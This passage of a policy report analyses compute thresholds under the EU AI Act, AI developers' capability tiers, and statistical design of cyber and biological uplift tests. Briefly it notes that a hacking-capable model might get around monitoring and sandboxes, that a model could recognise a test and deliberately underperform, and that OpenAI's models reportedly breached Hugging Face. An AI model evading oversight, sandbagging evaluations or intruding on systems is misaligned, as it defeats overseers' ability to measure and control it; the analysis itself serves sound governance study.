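The EU instead relies on delegated acts, which are amendments the Commission adopts under a power granted by the original law. Parliament and the member states' Council can object before an amendment takes effect. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act contains no automatic formula. Developers therefore know who will decide, but not when the threshold will move or in which direction. A company planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would escape the presumption of systemic risk if the Commission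 raised the threshold to 10²⁶, while one planning 5 × 10²⁴ could come under it if the Commission lowered the threshold to allow for better algorithms.

Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, though they acknowledge that providers could then face unexpected assessments. They suggest a minimum period between changes could add stability. Exempting runs already under way would also help, but it would let a few large models through under the old rule.

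A relative threshold updates automatically. It might be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would keep the number of models covered fairly steady. Because the largest known run can only get larger, the threshold never falls. A competitor's announcement may therefore free a developer from duties it had prepared for, but will not impose new ones halfway through a run. Developers can tolerate this uncertainty. However, a relative threshold also gives leading companies a reason to be selective about what they disclose, because their figures set the threshold for everyone else.

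The bigger problem is that a relative threshold stops covering models with known dangerous capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in today's largest model, which used ten times the threshold level of compute. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises fivefold too, and if efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for that capability falls by two-thirds. The ratio of compute needed to the threshold therefore shrinks fifteenfold a year, and new models with the same capability can fall below the threshold after about ten months. A fixed threshold starting at the same level would catch them for about 25 months. Erben and colleagues also mention tying the threshold to the overall trend in training compute. If the regulator published the trend line in advance, developers could look up the threshold for any future date, but models with the known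 capability could fall below it just as quickly.

Effective compute tries to correct for efficiency directly by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference model. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference model's would count as 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross a threshold of 10²⁵. This would suit a regulator who wanted to follow one level of capability over time. But the multiplier comes from the finished model's performance, so a developer can only guess at it when planning a run. Heim and Koessler add that there is no standard way to measure it and that publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress. They recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but, for now, advise regulators against it.

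The remaining option is to keep the compute threshold unchanged and add capability tests as a second trigger. Article 51 of the AI Act already allows this, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, but it is unclear whether every general-purpose model must be evaluated or how the EU's AI Office should divide its limited staff among them. Developers would struggle to plan for this trigger because test results arrive after they have paid for most of the training.

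It is still a better way to catch small dangerous models than lowering the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so could cover many older models. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend this mainly as a check on false reporting, but the AI Office could also use it to decide which models below the threshold to test first.

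## Capability tiers in AI developers' safety frameworks

Lawmakers have mostly left developers to set their own capability thresholds. California, for example, told large developers to describe theirs. Three of the best-known sets of thresholds are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

These frameworks cover a few very large dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion could count as a catastrophe under California's law, which sets the threshold at $1 billion, but would fall short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI also requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to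 remedy. It sets tiers for three kinds of capability that meet these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in the law. OpenAI handles its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does rely on them.

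### What triggers each tier

The table compares Anthropic's policy (including revisions up to May 2026), OpenAI's framework (April 2025), and the third version of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025). It condenses their wording.

| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, lower tier | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
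| Biological and chemical, upper tier | Helps make novel weapons (threshold revised in May 2026) | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | No upper tier |
| Cyber, lower tier | No tier since February 2026 | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
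| Cyber, upper tier | No tier | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | No upper tier |
| AI research, lower tier | No tier since February 2026; previously, fully automates entry-level research | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
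| AI research, upper tier | Compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

The three companies' frameworks are most alike on biological weapons. Each has a tier for models that would help people who now lack the skill or resources to make them. OpenAI sensibly uses a fixed 2021 baseline. If a developer compared each new model with last year's, every step could look small even when the total change was large.

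The frameworks differ most on cyber operations. Anthropic earlier listed these as a capability to investigate, without a formal threshold, and dropped the category in version 3.0 of its framework. A model that can break into hardened systems without human help would reach OpenAI's top tier but cross no cyber threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic can still choose to restrict such a model, but outsiders have no stated threshold to hold it to.

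The upper tiers for AI research in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks imply quite different rates of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, in version 3.1 of its policy, that its threshold is a doubling of the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks to produce in 2024, AI would have to cut that to about 10 weeks to reach Anthropic's threshold (the two baselines are not identical) and to 4 weeks to reach OpenAI's. OpenAI calls its speed-up threshold a lagging indicator, and its alternative trigger, the superhuman research agent, is supposed to be met first.

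Persuasion is missing from the table because only Google DeepMind has a tier for it, covering models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed its own persuasion category in April 2025, saying that these risks do not meet its definition of severe harm and often need a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society also has to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The Critical tier in the first version of OpenAI's framework had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm, although it would be difficult to measure how close a given model is to that level.

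### What each tier requires

For a model at the High tier, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. For biological and cyber capabilities, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. Together, refusals and similar barriers, monitoring and restricted access must address every plausible known route to severe harm.

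For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful ends nobody asked for) before using it on a large scale inside the company. This is because a model good at hacking might get around the monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that OpenAI relies on to manage all its other risks. High capability in AI research requires only the security controls, presumably because the danger is a speed-up inside the company and has little to do with customers.

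The halt to development at the Critical level lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 framework does not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no models at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Even at High, the central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written soon after the 2025 version appeared, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance. That seems right about the safeguards, but the duty to halt development at Critical is firmer because whether a company has stopped is a yes-or-no question.

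Before Google DeepMind makes a model that has reached one of its capability levels generally available, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the AI-research levels, large-scale internal use also requires a safety case. To protect model weights, the company uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, in which higher levels are meant to withstand more capable attackers. It recommends level 2 for the biological and cyber tiers, level 3 for the lower AI-research tier and level 4 for full automation.

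Anthropic used to have the strictest link between tier and action. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model in only two situations. Either the model was far enough below the capability thresholds that the existing AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards were adequate, or Anthropic had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need anything stronger. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk by other means in the meantime and, as a last resort, withdraw the model or delete its weights. This was close to Karnofsky's idea of an if-then commitment.

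Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced much of this with public reporting. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and leaves the safety levels to an appendix of notes. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Outsiders may learn more from a Risk Report than from a tier label, but the report does not by itself oblige Anthropic to act when the estimated risk is high.

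### Who decides and what permits an exception

All three companies keep the final decision in-house. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can do so without waiting for the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

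Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. This is a stronger outside check than the one in OpenAI's framework, which makes independent opinions optional, but it applies only to the quality of the report. Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

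The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may not change much here, because an auditor can hardly fault a company for using discretion that its own framework gives it.

The main exception is that OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

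It can make sense for OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If terrorists can already get the same help from the rival's unprotected model, strict refusals by OpenAI prevent few attacks and inconvenience many legitimate researchers. The requirement to remain stricter than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the laxest developer, but OpenAI could still drop most of its safeguards if the rival had almost none. If every company had the same clause, all their safeguards could weaken towards those of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

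A competitor can also affect the outcome without the explicit exception, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it assesses whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI therefore compares a model's biological capabilities with the tools of 2021, but judges its safeguards partly against what rivals have on the market today. A competitor's release could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking or announcing the exception.

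Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework. It described some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy also made an exception for cases where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

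### How the tiers have changed

Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly since the first version in September 2023. When it published version 2.0 a year later, it admitted to several lapses, including tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split the AI-research threshold in two.

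Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It took effect eight days before the company first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model.

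On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model had not crossed the lower AI-research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The largest change came two weeks later, when version 3.0 of its framework dropped the promise to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

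Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings and would make the company's decisions more transparent. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace for everyone and the world would be less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023 and could have made it then.

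A commenter made much the same point in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writing that the company could have stated from the start that its promise depended on others making equivalent ones. The commenter thought the old policy "clearly was communicating itself as an unconditional policy", and that the change to a conditional one was therefore massive. The old policy was not quite unconditional, because it had a footnote about competitors, but the footnote applied only once a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. It is far more common for a company to lack a significant lead, and in a close race perhaps no company has one.

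In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is. The earlier promise was valuable because, before the pressure to carry on was greatest, employees, customers and regulators could predict what Anthropic would do.

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" tiers because they had played no practical part in its decisions. This left High as the lowest formal tier. The framework still allows for some early warning, since OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics without tiers, partly because people outside classified programmes cannot study nuclear weapons properly.

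In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the work became more urgent because OpenAI's own models had breached the AI company Hugging Face and because early evidence indicated that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cyber.

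On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest public text of the framework, so OpenAI seems not to have updated it first, as it had expected to. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused some of the work, but the public framework has no Critical standard for judging whether those measures were enough for development to continue.

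The rewrite may move the main checkpoint from release to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if the model had not crossed a threshold. The company is working on a framework to codify this. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI also proposed common capability thresholds for the industry in late November, so that careful developers would not lose ground to careless ones. If companies agreed on these thresholds, they would have less need for exceptions about competitors.

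Both companies made their biggest changes when their models were near or over a threshold. They may have weakened the rules as soon as the rules became burdensome, or they may have revised them for a legitimate reason, since developers learn most about a threshold when a model comes near it. Whether a change loosened or tightened the rules helps to show which explanation is more likely. Anthropic's changes of May 2025 and February 2026 loosened its obligations just before or just as they were likely to constrain it, whereas OpenAI signalled stricter controls in 2026 but has yet to publish the new rules.

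### How precise the frameworks are

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists nine elements that recur across developers' policies. They include conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests, a timetable for testing, oversight inside and outside the company, and a process for updating the policy. METR notes that each policy is distinct. The list is useful for checking whether a framework has left out something important, but a company that promises only to consider halting development can have the same element as one that promises to halt.

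*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve substantially by adopting practices already in use.

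They found that companies generally don't quantify the risk they will tolerate or specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. The low marks for risk tolerance are partly a result of the standard, which expects a numerical limit when the risk estimates needed to set one are still poor, as Anterola and colleagues found for biological weapons. The lack of clear pause thresholds is harder to excuse. OpenAI's Critical tier does call for a halt, but in cyber it depends on phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", and reasonable people could disagree about whether "many" means 5 systems or 50. OpenAI does set scores in advance for its automated tests, but these only indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group can weigh them against other evidence.

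An exact score may prove to be a poor measure of the danger, but a vague threshold makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. The assessment dates from December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which made its policy less definite on this point.

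## Setting a capability trigger and testing whether it has been crossed

Anterola and colleagues propose replacing the companies' vaguer thresholds with a minimum trigger shared by all developers, based on a standard test that outsiders could repeat, though each company could still set a stricter threshold. They consider three risks and arrive at triggers for cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not for biological weapons.

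### Putting a figure on expected harm

One estimate of the harm that AI adds through misuse covers ten types of attack. For each type, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, first with the model and then without it. The difference between the two results is the harm that AI adds.

One of the ten is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. The baseline without AI assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 billion. The scenario with AI assumes that anyone can use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that attackers make 5,000 extra attempts, 60 per cent of which succeed. This adds $12 billion of damage.

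That figure is lower than the result of their formula because it counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the total would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $132 billion, and the harm added by AI would be $32 billion.

The parameter values are Anterola and colleagues' own priors. They take the baseline of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage from an outside estimate with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, then choose values for the ten types of attack that add up to that baseline. The 60 per cent success rate comes from a simulated network without defenders. When they instead multiply the estimated chances of getting through each phase of such an attack, they get 8.4 per cent, and they don't resolve this sevenfold gap. They also leave out any help AI gives to defenders.

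Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, compared with a limit of $1 billion. That limit is borrowed from California's definition of catastrophic risk, although California's figure applies to a single incident. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, almost all of it by helping with phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime. On these numbers, a trigger based on expected harm should have fired well before any model completed the attack.

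Anterola and colleagues say that their cyber trigger does not depend on the dollar estimates. They use the estimates as one input when choosing the threshold, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended, and to compare a model's exposure under different forms of release.

### The cyber triggers

They propose three triggers of increasing severity. The lowest is any full completion of "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The second concerns finding and exploiting real software flaws without human help, and the third concerns breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. They suggest testing the second with a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on known flaws, but they do not give a pass mark. The best success rate on that benchmark was about 20 per cent. They offer no test with a hardened target for the third.

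The Last Ones has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. According to the news site The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without login details and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the network is an easy target in some respects, because nobody is defending it and the model faces no penalty for setting off alerts.

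Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. The rule has to fix this limit because models do better with more tokens, so a developer could otherwise keep its model below the trigger by cutting attempts short. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the technical report published with the model) also notes that results kept improving up to the limit. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might still succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

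If any completion counts, the regulator also doesn't have to defend a particular cut-off, such as a 5 per cent success rate. No model had completed the attack before 2026. The table combines figures from Anterola and colleagues with AISI's account of how many runs had the full budget.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions | Runs with the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (at 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | None |
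| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 10 |

AISI has published different counts for the last two models. It first reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, the figure Anterola and colleagues use. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 in 10 as the latest result. AISI does not explain the change for GPT-5.5, but chance alone could easily produce it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3 to 56 per cent for a count of 2 in 10, and about 7 to 65 per cent for a count of 3 in 10.

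For Mythos Preview, the count rose from 3 to 6 after AISI received a later saved version of the model (a newer checkpoint). The average of 22 steps in the table is for the earlier version. The newer version may well be better, but a difference in counts at least this large would appear in about 37 per cent of such comparisons even if the two were equally capable.

All these counts are above zero, so any of them crosses the lowest trigger. If both companies had followed that trigger, both would have had to strengthen their safeguards in April 2026. But only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold.

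### How many trials are enough

Anterola and colleagues add a statistical condition so that one noisy result doesn't decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. They use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a range of plausible true success rates from the number of successes and trials. The trigger fires when the lower end of this range is above zero.

Requiring the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero is the same as requiring at least one completion. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success always puts the lower bound above zero. One success in 10 trials gives a lower bound of about 0.25 per cent, and one success in 1,000 trials would also set off the trigger. The condition therefore gives no protection against a single lucky run.

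To provide that protection, the rule would have to require a lower bound above some positive rate. If that rate were 5 per cent, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 trials to cross the trigger. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below it on AISI's first count and crossed it on the second, which is a good reason not to rely on 10 trials.

It is probably worse to conclude from a few failed trials that a model lacks a capability than to mistake a lucky success for proof that it has one. An attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once, so even a model with a low success rate can be dangerous.

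Ten failures in 10 trials are weak evidence that a model's success rate is very low. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail 10 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 26 per cent. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had only five runs each with the full budget, the upper bound is 45 per cent.

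The next table shows how often 10 trials would reveal a capability, and how many trials a tester would need for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |

A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would therefore fail all 10 trials of a 10-trial test more often than not. Testers can afford to run more trials. On a later AISI test, a typical run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price per token, 59 runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $14,000. Even if another model cost ten times as much to run, testing it would cost little compared with training it.

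Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of trials in advance, but they don't say what it should be. A developer that wants to stay below the trigger has an incentive to choose a small number, so the rule should set a minimum. Fifty-nine trials would be a reasonable minimum if regulators want to detect a 5 per cent success rate. But more trials reduce only the role of chance, so they would not help if a model recognised the test and deliberately performed worse.

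### A harder range

In December 2026, AISI published results from a test much closer to the third trigger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

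AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The models succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78 per cent at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, so chance is not much of an issue. What they succeeded at is less clear, because a configuration error in the router let them reach internal systems directly. The runs therefore did not test whether they could get through the outer defences. The models' safeguards were also off, and the network had no security team watching for intruders.

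The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the result a conservative estimate of the models' abilities.

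Whether the result crosses the third trigger depends on what counts as "hardened" and where the attack has to start, and Anterola and colleagues define neither. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network, which would help settle the second point. A cautious regulator would probably act on the December result without waiting for those tests.

### Why biology has no number

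In principle, the same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Researchers can check their estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports, records of software flaws and simulated networks. Experts can refine their guesses about sophisticated biological attacks but have no outcomes to check them against, because there have been almost no recent attempts, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the casualties are hypothetical.

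Anterola and colleagues break an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Several stages depend on materials or hands-on laboratory skill, which a language model can't easily supply. The researchers argue that while those stages remain difficult, even a large improvement in planning may hardly raise the overall chance of success. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are making these stages easier.

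That is true of the absolute probability, but the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall probability. If a model doubles the chance of getting through the planning stage, an overall probability of one in a million becomes one in 500,000. The risk is still very low, but the biological trigger they sketch is based on this kind of relative increase.

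The trigger would use simulations to combine experts' estimates for each stage. It would fire if the 90th percentile of the simulated improvement exceeded a preset ratio, such as 2, and most of the improvement came from the difficult physical stages. At a ratio of 2, a one-in-ten chance that the model doubles an attacker's odds could be enough. The rule is sensibly cautious, but nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates it needs.

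Existing tests cannot establish whether a model has crossed a capability trigger. Models already score near the maximum on some sets of questions about biological threats, so these no longer distinguish between models. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent, but answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work.

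Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. They compare the plans people write with and without a model's help, and Anthropic set a twofold improvement as its warning sign. The improvement was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5, while evaluators judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so there is little reason to treat 1.97 as safely below 2. Other companies cannot repeat the trials independently.

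### Criteria for uplift in weapons planning

Also in July 2026, researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out a more formal decision rule for uplift, the extra ability a model gives a non-expert compared with public tools, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans for set scenarios. One group used only a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

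The main criterion is "material uplift", which requires the model to improve scores on at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success, by at least 10 per cent of the scale. The improvement must also be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This must hold both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. To declare overall uplift, Gupta and colleagues also require expert-level instruction, practical guidance and a sufficient estimated chance of success.

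Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, but in all four areas experts rated at least 19 per cent of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction, above the 10 per cent threshold for that criterion. The model would therefore have crossed a threshold in four areas under a rule based on the quality of its instructions, but in only one under a rule based on how much people improved. Improvement is the better test of added danger, because an excellent explanation adds little if people can already find an equally good one online.

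After the study, the developers trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. They then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Requiring several conditions reduces false alarms but makes missed alarms more likely. Suppose researchers compare 45 plans written with a model and 90 written without it. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale and the researchers correct for 10 comparisons, they will find a statistically significant difference only about half the time when the true improvement is 10 points. Even when they do, the revised plans must also pass. A negative result therefore does not show that the capability is absent.

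The 10 per cent requirement also suits some measures better than others. For the biological plans written with the model, the lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 per cent. A model that had doubled that chance from 1.3 per cent would have met a twofold standard like Anthropic's, but the increase would have been only 1.3 percentage points, well short of 10. Another measure, such as accuracy, could still trigger the rule, but a small absolute increase in the chance of a catastrophe may matter more than a large gain in accuracy.

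Gupta and colleagues' study provides part of what Anterola and colleagues found missing in biology. It scores separate stages, compares them with an explicit baseline and covers most of the process, though participants didn't have to choose the weapon or target. Other companies have not yet adopted its method as a common standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinion, and the study does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

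### A break in the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for automated AI research that is crossed when a company's AI progress runs at five times its earlier rate for at least three months. They use the rate of progress instead of estimating harm because automated research could make many dangers worse at once.

The figure of 12 months of extra progress comes from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, would produce that much over a year. If the "several months" in OpenAI's fivefold threshold means three, the company would make 15 months of progress in that time, which is also 12 months extra. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either.

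To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The rate is

r = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases

and the trigger fires if r is at least five times the baseline rate and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If the company kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the trigger might never fire.

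They try the rule on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, up from the 145 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4, which comes from just two earlier Claude models. The trigger requires five times the baseline, so Mythos Preview fell well short and would have needed a score of about 175.

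The two companies' thresholds match only for those durations. If progress ran at three times the old rate for a year, a company would make two years of extra progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, but the fivefold trigger would never fire. A better rule might count the extra progress over a rolling year and fire when it reached 12 months, whatever the rate.

Using release dates also creates a loophole. If Mythos Preview had scored 175, Anthropic could have lowered the rate to about four times the baseline by releasing it a month later. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but companies do not always disclose that date, so outside auditors might have to verify it.

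The index also cannot show why progress has accelerated. A company might have bought more chips, but Anthropic's threshold applies only if automation is plausibly a major cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at changes in computing power and at benchmarks of AI research ability. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model.

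## How wide the tolerance band should be

A developer that tests its models every few months may not find out that one has become dangerous until the next test, and then needs time to install safeguards. The warning level therefore has to be far enough below the action level to cover how much models improve between tests, how much they improve while the developer installs safeguards, and how far the tests may understate what a model can do.

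### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures its models by task horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The action level is 16 hours. Horizons double every four months, tests come every three months, safeguards take two months to install, and a test may understate a model's horizon by a factor of 1.5. All these numbers are illustrative. The formula is

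warning level = action level ÷ (2^((test interval + installation time) ÷ doubling time) × error factor)

which gives 16 ÷ (2^(5/4) × 1.5), or about 4.5 hours.

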